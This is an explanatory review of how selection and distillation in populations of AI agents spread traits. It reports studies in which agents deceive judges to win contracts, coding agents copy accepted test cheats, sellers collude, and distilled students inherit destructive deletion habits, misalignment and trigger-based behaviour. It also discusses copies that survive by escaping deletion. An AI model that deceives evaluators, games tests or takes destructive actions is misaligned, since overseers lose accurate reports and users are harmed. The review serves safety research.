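The study is weak evidence that variety doesn't help. LeRoy and Kolb base their conclusion on the overlap of the standard deviations, 180 and 154 points, which measure how much single games vary, not how uncertain the averages are. A difference of 45 points would be borderline significant with 100 test games per group and clearly significant with 1,000. Most of the team was also familiar in every test game. The study does show that ordinary training doesn't always produce fragile conventions, perhaps because agents need to agree on little to spot and catch targets.

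Chirra and colleagues give a language model two hours to write a program that plays the game. They instruct it to make the program cooperate well with programs from independent runs, but it can test the program only with partners it has written itself. The finished program plays without the language model. Programs by different models also worked well together, including in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. When the researchers instead asked only for a high score with a copy of the program, the more capable models wrote more specialised programs, and the gap between self-play and cross-play grew.

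There was no training population, though Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test its program against, which amounts to a small population. A more important difference may be that the language models have read much of the same text, so they may share a sense of the obvious thing to do. Networks that start from random weights have no such common ground. Chirra and colleagues accept that this may help, but they think memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six original kitchens. Nearly all the partners were programs or trained networks, so the results may not carry over to people.

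In Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another hints about cards they can't see themselves, the programs scored at most about 22 of 25 points when paired with copies of themselves, while networks trained by self-play scored over 24. But when paired with a bot that follows human players' conventions, the best of those networks scored 5.6, while a program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote after reading a description of the conventions scored 20.3. The researchers then trained a network by self-play with an additional loss for departing from that program's moves. It scored 24.3 with a copy of itself and 21.7 with the bot. The written conventions determined which of many possible strategies the network learned, and self-play made it good at that strategy.

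### When the extra agents are worth their cost

A store of checkpoints requires less compute than any other kind of population, but playing against them yields less training data than self-play. Both sides of a self-play game provide data, whereas a frozen opponent provides none, so an agent that plays half its games against checkpoints gets a quarter less data per game on average. Dedicated attackers, such as AlphaStar's exploiters, require far more compute. In the nine-round Go defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as retraining the program, although both amounts were small compared with the program's original training.

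Given these drawbacks, self-play with a well-tuned penalty for predictability is the better starting point for a two-player zero-sum game with a fast simulator. A developer can then train one or two attackers before deciding whether to use a league. In Go, training a successful attacker took 5% to 26% of the compute used to train the program it attacked. If the attackers win easily, exploiters are probably worth adding, but they should start from different strategies so that they don't all find the same weakness.

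A population is more likely to be worthwhile when an agent will meet strangers whose habits affect its results, as in a race or a shared kitchen. Self-play scores don't reveal failures with strangers, because the agent's usual partners already follow its conventions. The pool doesn't have to be large, and the racing league added only two kinds of ready-made opponents to the agent's own checkpoints. But the pool must resemble the agents or people that the finished agent will meet. *Alpha-Kitten*'s fixed opponents improved results against outsiders but lowered the agents' rank within the population. When a task is simple enough to write a program for, a language model may be cheaper than either approach. Chirra and colleagues ran their main experiments on two subscriptions costing about $200 a month each.

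## What competition among evolving agents selects for

When population-based training copied the best Capture the Flag agents, it also changed their internal rewards in ways no developer had specified. If agents differ, copies resemble their originals, and higher-scoring agents are copied more often, then traits that raise the score become more common, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

Suppose half the agents in a population earn 10 points each for doing a task. The other half do the task equally well but also mislead the judge, which earns them 2 extra points. If each agent's number of copies is proportional to its score, the ratio of misleading agents to honest ones grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. The misleading agents' share rises from 50% to 55% after one generation, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. The average score climbs from 11 to almost 12, but the work doesn't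 improve.

The general rule is an equation that George Price published in 1972:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average change in *z* during copying

Here, *z* is any trait, *f* is an agent's score, and *f̄* is the average score. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to score higher. In the example, it is 0.045 in the first generation, which accounts for the rise from 50% to about 55%. The last term is zero because the copies are exact.

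A trait spreads if it is correlated with success and is preserved when agents are copied. If no opponent exploits a weakness, selection does nothing to remove it, which is one possible reason KataGo kept its blind spots in Go.

### Harris's model

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) extends this reasoning to AI systems that design their own successors. Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but a program might write a very different successor. Harris therefore models evolution as a tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing each possible successor. People decide how much computing power each program's lineage gets, and that amount is the program's fitness.

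Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, since every program might design a slightly worse one. Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest level any line of programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability *η* of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself.

The proof compares growth rates. Locked copies with nearly the maximum fitness multiply by nearly the maximum factor in every generation, while programs with lower fitness multiply more slowly. Unlocked programs with high fitness also fall behind, because a share *η* of their successors are locked copies. The best locked copies eventually displace all other programs.

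To study deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

*f* = *f*<sub>C</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>

Suppose a program's score is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators, and programs inherit the two traits independently. If capability can add at most 10 points and deception at most 2, a program scores the maximum of 12 only if it has the highest level of both. Because the population converges to the maximum score, it ends up as capable and as deceptive as it can be.

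This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If deception took resources away from capability, or if evaluators often caught deceivers and stopped copying them, the fittest program might be honest. The model also gives each program a fixed fitness, whatever the other programs do, so it describes selection by a judge better than it describes a tournament, where an agent's score depends on its opponents.

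Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but it wouldn't end reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. High average fitness also wouldn't be enough if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

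### Bluffing

Even an objective criterion can favour deception if misleading an opponent is part of the game. Suppose a poker pot contains one chip. Player A has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless hand the other half, and may bet one more chip. Player B has a middling hand and can call or fold.

Suppose two agents, A and B, play a simplified poker game for a pot of one chip. A is equally likely to hold a good hand, which always wins, or a worthless one, which always loses. A can bet one chip, and B then calls or folds. If A bets only with good hands, B learns to fold, and A averages 0.5 chips. If A also bets with half of its worthless hands, a third of its bets are bluffs, and B averages zero against a bet whether it calls or folds. In equilibrium, B calls half of these bets and A averages 0.75 chips. Any training method that gets close to the equilibrium will therefore produce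 an agent that bluffs.

Bluffing does no harm in poker, because both players expect it and nobody else relies on their bets. But selection favors any deception that helps an agent win, whether it misleads the opponent or the judge, so developers have to make sure that misleading the judge doesn't help.

### Lying to win contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that deceive their judge. Two language-model agents bid for a contract, and each has a private description of what it can do. A client agent acts as the judge, seeing only the bidders' public statements and picking the winner. An auditor agent also sees the private descriptions and counts false claims. After a session, a bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

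The researchers tested six models on 50 scenarios. When they explicitly allowed deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 70% to 82%. The paper reports that the number of false claims also rose, but its results show a slight fall, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session.

| | Allowed, before | Allowed, after | Not mentioned, before | Not mentioned, after |
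|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 7% | 41% | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a false claim | 94% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.56 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Turns with deception | 67% | 76% | 48% | 63% |

The agents already made false claims in most sessions before the rewrite, so the rewrite didn't create the deception. Win rates rose about sixfold while the number of false claims rose by only 7–10%, so the agents didn't win more just by lying more often. They may have learned to lie more convincingly or to write better bids.

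Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour truthful strategies when rewriting their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. It deceived in only about 40% of its turns, but it made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided rewrite. The "honesty-guided" agents were therefore not very honest, so their results are weak evidence of how well honest agents would do.

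The main evidence in favour of deception comes from taking instructions developed in one scenario and reusing them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with instructions that encouraged deception, while Qwen won only two-thirds of the time with instructions that encouraged honesty. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new tasks more easily than honesty does, though nine scenarios is a small sample.

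The researchers also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. The experiment can't establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no population of agents copied the winners. GPT-4o also played both the client and the auditor. The researchers found its judgements consistent with human ones, but a different kind of client might have been harder to fool.

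### Competing for audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a procedure closer to selection. A language model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write messages like the one the majority chose, and discarded the other. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

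El and Zou trained two models with 8 billion parameters, then had GPT-4o check messages on new topics for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the readers' comments.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
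| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts but fell in Llama's.

The link between winning and deceiving is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. When training used the readers' comments, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only half a percentage point more often than chance, yet misrepresentation rose by 40%. In that case, the false claims may have been a side effect of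 the training rather than the reason readers preferred the pitches.

People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the preference is not just a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. But that test measured how persuasive the pitches were, not whether people were responding to the false claims.

### Cheating that spreads by example

A trait can also spread among agents whose weights never change, if they read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report problems they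 couldn't solve as specified.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automated check had labelled accepted or rejected. If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% if the record contained only honest work.

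Vaid separated the effect of the label from the effect of seeing the method. When lone agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so the method alone had some effect. Approval had a large effect even without an example. When lone agents read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and did not read that sentence.

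Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when it was labelled accepted.

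In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and left the submissions unlabelled. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% did three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

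Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. At least in this setting, a population of such agents would have had no cheating to pass on.

These results are evidence about whether cheating survives copying, not about selection in Price's sense, because no agent got more copies for cheating. Whether it survives depends on what gets passed on. In the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit carried over strongly through a shared record of accepted code but only slightly through notes. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a shared memory or training data would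 have lasting effects.

### Collusion

Agents can also raise their scores by helping one another at someone else's expense. Suppose two sellers each set a high or low price every day, and their profits match the payoffs in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, where a high price counts as cooperation and a low price as defection. Over 200 days, two sellers that play tit for tat earn 600 each, while two that always set the low price earn 200 each.

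If profit decides which sellers get copied, tit for tat can do well for the same reason as in Axelrod's tournaments. But cooperation between sellers amounts to price fixing, and customers pay higher prices as a result. If the agents in Weis and colleagues' experiments had been sellers, the cooperation they learned while maximising their own rewards would have been collusion.

Copying sellers according to their margin over their rival would remove this incentive. Two sellers with high prices both have a margin of 0, and either can get ahead by undercutting the other. But the same rule would also eliminate useful cooperation. Tit for tat would do badly under it, because it never finishes a match ahead of its opponent.

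Entries in a tournament can collude across matches as well. If one program always cooperates while the other defects, the defector earns 5 points a round, or 1,000 over 200 rounds, compared with 600 for mutual cooperation. A team from the University of Southampton used this tactic in a 2004 rerun of Axelrod's tournament. It submitted many programs that identified one another by their opening moves, and most of them then sacrificed their own scores to put a few at the top. Developers who choose which agents to copy by average score could reward the same behaviour if it arose in training.

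### Changing the selection rule

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated how different tests change a population of models over many generations. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which is how good or bad it is for the world, and a signal, which is how good it looks on a test. A deceptive belief has a bad true value but a good signal. Models with better signals are more likely to be copied.

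If *ρ* is the correlation between signal and value, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π)

Before selection, the deceptive share is 25% when the test contains no information about true value, and about 10% when *ρ* is 0.8. Selection removes beliefs with bad signals, so with an uninformative test, the deceptive share rose from 25% to 35%. With a perfect test, there were no deceptive beliefs to select. Making copying depend more strongly on test scores barely changed the final share and mainly made the population settle faster.

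Eicher then allowed beliefs to mutate and the tests to change, and compared several measures with a fixed test and no mutation:

- **Updating the questions** to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's average true value and had no clear effect on test scores.
- **Improving detection**, so that signals tracked value more closely over time, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores.
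- **Combining both with mutation** cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no clear change in test scores.

Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, but better detection alone did reduce deception, and a lower test score isn't necessarily a loss when the test has become stricter. Mutation by itself raised test scores by more than better detection lowered them, which may be why the combination didn't seem to lower scores. The simulation didn't test the measures in pairs, so it can't show which of them are necessary in the combination. It also represents each belief as just a pair of numbers, and no model in it can plan how to pass a test.

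A gentler option is to keep the objective and give the agents' designer more information. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs for Cleanup, a game in which ten agents pick apples that grow only if some agents clean a river. An agent loses a point for cleaning, but everyone benefits. After each attempt, the language model received either the average reward alone or that reward plus measures such as equality and how long the apples lasted. In both cases, its instructions were to maximise reward.

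| | Total reward per step, reward only | With group measures | Equality, reward only | With group measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same, and it can be negative when some of them lose points. According to Gallego, a low reward can mean either that there are too few cleaners, so the apples run out early, or that there are too many, so the cleaners give up a lot of reward and equality falls. The language model can therefore use the extra measures to tell which way to change the program. In Gathering, which doesn't have this ambiguity, the extra measures made little difference to reward. Each result comes from only three runs, and the ranges overlap for Gemini.

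Selecting agents on extra measures doesn't protect against an agent that can tamper with the game. In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and it found five. These raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the group measures, so a developer who selected on all of these numbers together would still have chosen agents that used the exploits.

### Breeding or natural selection

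In all these cases, people chose what to reward. A more alarming possibility is that AI systems reproduce without anyone deciding which ones to copy. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in PNAS in April 2026 that such "evolvable AI" may emerge soon. They distinguish breeder scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment.

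They don't consider breeding entirely safe either. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the research took place, AI developers, unlike animal breeders, will probably select for cognitive capacity, which may erode their control over the AI. Imperfect control over reproduction may also make matters worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* (2026) compares this to antibiotic resistance, because if people delete most unauthorised copies, the survivors will be those best at escaping deletion.

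The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that this is close. He argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current AI development is domesticated evolution, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. Boudry and Friederich (2025) argued earlier, in *The Selfish Machine*, that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI, since the people doing the selecting may prefer obedience. They agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

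The disagreement is therefore mostly about how near the danger is and what to do under uncertainty. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry*. The principle holds that a lack of certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm.

PSRO, leagues and population-based training are forms of breeding, since developers write the rule for copying and can stop the process. Boudry's objection is a good reason to doubt that agents in such populations will start to compete for their own survival. It is less reassuring about deception and cheating, because breeders can select against a trait only if they notice it. In El and Zou's study, simulated readers selected for popular messages, and only a separate check revealed the extra disinformation.

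Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems until they can measure where a system stands. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both the model and the system around it, and help regulators decide when to restrict copying or change what gets selected.

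## What a distilled agent inherits from its teachers

A trait that has spread through a population of agents, such as a habit of misleading the judge, can outlast the population if developers distil those agents into one and deploy it widely. Distillation can also drop a strategy that the population needed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

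1. A teacher gets standing instructions that give it a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes any answer that isn't a well-formed list.
3. A student that starts from the same base model learns to produce the same lists.
4. A control student learns from a teacher without the trait, and both students answer questions about their favourite animal.

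The first student tends to pick up the teacher's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning. They also found it with misalignment (here, a tendency to give harmful answers). The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on numbers is *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>, its preference for owls is *w*<sub>2</sub>, and both weights start at 0. Giving the teacher the trait raises its *w*<sub>2</sub> to 1, so its output on numbers also becomes 1. When the student learns to match that output, gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. The student now has half the trait, although it never trained on a question about owls. If the student had a different base model, its output on numbers might be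 *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>, and the same training would move *w*<sub>2</sub> to −0.5, away from the trait.

Agents in a population usually share a base model. AlphaStar's and PopuLoRA's agents did, as do the specialist language models that several developers merge. No experiment described here distilled a tournament population, so the risk to such populations is an inference, but their usual design fits the conditions under which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

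### How far the effect holds up

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found it weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It also appeared, usually more weakly, when the teacher continued chess openings instead of lists of numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the most sceptical account. In one of their tests, a student named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but only 13% of the time with an empty prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. That finding would do little to rule out the effect in a population made of adapters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model.

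Tang and colleagues also tested whether a shared base model is necessary. When students trained on recorded lists of numbers, 97% of those with the same base as their teacher showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the student's and teacher's base models differed in initial weights and in the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

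In on-policy distillation, sharing a base model did not consistently increase transfer from teacher to student. The student writes the text, which may not mention any animals, but the teacher still assigns a probability to "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in one version of the method, transfer fell sharply. Choosing teachers with a different base is therefore weak protection in on-policy distillation, which developers commonly use to merge specialists.

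### Harmful habits

Students can also inherit traits more serious than a favourite animal. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow sets of bad answers. They then trained students on harmless prompts. The table shows how often students based on Llama 3.1 gave coherent but misaligned answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

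| Training method | Varied requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Students still picked up misalignment from their teachers when misaligned answers were screened out, even in on-policy distillation, where the student wrote the answers itself. Nief and colleagues had found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, so the failure of one trait to transfer is weak evidence that another won't. Distillation from aligned teachers also brought misaligned students back close to their original level of alignment.

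In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied habits of action, which are closer to game strategies. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing a directory. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest. They also trained a control teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions, such as archiving.

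| | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something when tools were live |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Results in the first column ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. A language model that audited the filtered plans found only one of 1,200 objectionable, and removing it didn't reduce the effect. The filter may have contributed to the effect, because it discarded up to 84% of a teacher's plans, and which tasks survived could carry information.

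### Checking the teachers

Both studies suggest testing the teachers instead of only cleaning their output. Dang and colleagues recommend giving teacher and student ambiguous tasks, where a bad habit is possible but not required. If a teacher fails, a developer can leave it out, but then loses whatever that teacher did well.

Such tests only find traits that somebody thought to test for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that doesn't require a guess. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher and look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same every time. Suppose four such runs change the weights by these amounts in two directions:

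| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Mathematical skill | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |

The mean alone points mostly towards mathematics, but dividing it by the variance singles out the trait. A developer can then exaggerate that change to see what the model starts talking about, or subtract it. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, subtraction removed animal preferences with almost no effect on task performance. However, the method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, and a habit that appears only in special circumstances may be too inconsistent for it to find.

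A teacher may have an unwanted trait even if its student shows no sign of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's hidden instructions from the training data, even when the student's behaviour hardly changed. A different student trained on the same data might have picked up the trait.

Changing the training data can also reduce the unwanted traits a student inherits. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a student on 1,000 examples 16 times each instead of 16,000 examples once. The inherited animal preference fell from 34% to 2%, while the student's gain in mathematics was unaffected. They don't know why this works or whether it would work for misalignment. They also cite earlier work in which mixing data from teachers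 with different biases reduced transfer. A varied population might therefore dilute the quirks of individual members, but probably not a trait they all inherited from a common ancestor.

### Strategies that disappear

Suppose a poker pot holds one chip, and an opponent with a worthless hand bets 50. In the population's mixture, policies with 98% of the weight fold, and policies with the other 2% call and win. The bluff loses an average of 0.02 chips (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02). The table shows what happens if a student calls less often.

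| Student's chance of calling | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Bluffer's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.95 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.020 | 1.00 |

Under reverse KL, which on-policy distillation usually uses, a student that never calls in this situation has a loss of only 0.02, the same as if it chose between two moves 60–40 where its teachers choose 50–50. If bets this large make up one decision in a thousand, never calling them adds 0.00002 to the average loss. Forward KL rules out never calling but barely discourages calling only once in a thousand times.

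The damage is large here because the bet is 50 times the pot. In a game whose only scores are 1 and −1, dropping a policy with 2% of the weight can't raise an opponent's average score by more than 0.04. The greater danger in such a game is losing a response that every teacher has learned but rarely uses. If an early attack occurs in one training match in a thousand, a student that never learns to repel it can still do as well as its teachers in the other 999, but an opponent can then use that attack in every match.

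These examples are calculated from the loss and don't show how often trained students lose strategies. Askin and colleagues expect on-policy distillation to copy what the student already tends to do, not everything the teacher can do. Some developers save computation by using only the teacher's few most likely tokens, which removes the signal about unlikely ones.

The closest measurement comes from Dang and colleagues, who trained a teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase. It did so in 18% to 64% of triggered tasks, depending on the run, but its students inherited none of this behaviour. The researchers caution that the teacher may not have learned the behaviour firmly enough to pass it on, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that triggered behaviour can pass to a student. A defence that appears only in response to an unusual attack could disappear in the same way.

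A developer can check for this by comparing the student's action probabilities with its teachers' in the positions that exploiters create. Without access to the probabilities, the developer needs about 150 trials in the same position to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an action that the student takes 2% of the time. Replaying the league's frozen exploiters against the student takes little compute, but it tests only for old weaknesses. The student is a new policy and may have new ones, so the developer also needs to train exploiters against it from scratch. The results should include the worst match-up as well as the average.

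### Many copies with the same weakness

Once many people use the same agent, an opponent who finds a weakness in one copy can exploit it in all of them. Copies also make poor backups for one another. If three agents each err on 10% of questions, a majority of them is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

Even models from different companies are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

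*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that errors in a foundation model carry over to models fine-tuned from it. Neither study tested copies of a single distilled agent, but copies have identical weights, so their errors should be at least as closely correlated.

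*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Developers could apply this measure to any agent they plan to use as a backup or judge. On questions with four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. If they agree much more often than that, the second model will miss many of the first one's mistakes.

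### Tracing a behaviour to its source

A tournament log can record which agent copied which, and when. Distillation merges what several teachers contribute into one set of weights, so researchers can no longer use the log to trace a particular behaviour to its source.

Experiments can recover some of this information. Askin and colleagues used one teacher that was misaligned in medical tutoring and another that was misaligned in summarising sports texts. They trained students with each teacher, both on that teacher's own answers and on the other's. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers in medical tutoring.

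| | Answers from the medical teacher | Answers from the sports teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Medical teacher supplies the probabilities | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Sports teacher supplies the probabilities | 5.0% | 8.5% |

The source of the probabilities mattered far more than the source of the text. When an unwanted behaviour appears in a student, a developer could therefore repeat the distillation, leaving out a different teacher each time, and see when the behaviour disappears. Each version would need several runs, because Dang and colleagues' results varied so much between runs. The test would fail if two teachers had inherited the same trait, because either could pass it on alone. The developer would then have to test the checkpoints of the teachers' common ancestors.

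That is possible only if someone kept the checkpoints. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't precisely reverse changes to a model's weights, and that tools an agent makes for itself have no outside audit trail. The records should also include the teachers' training data. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to give teachers a preference, and found that moving the relevant sentences from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about as biased but made them pass on much less of the preference. Testing the teachers alone wouldn't have predicted that difference.

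Inherited traits are even harder to trace through longer chains of distillation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning covers a single round of distillation and leaves open whether traits survive several. In XLand, each generation's best agent taught the next for five generations. Developers who work this way could check whether traits survive by giving the first teacher a harmless preference and testing every later generation for it.
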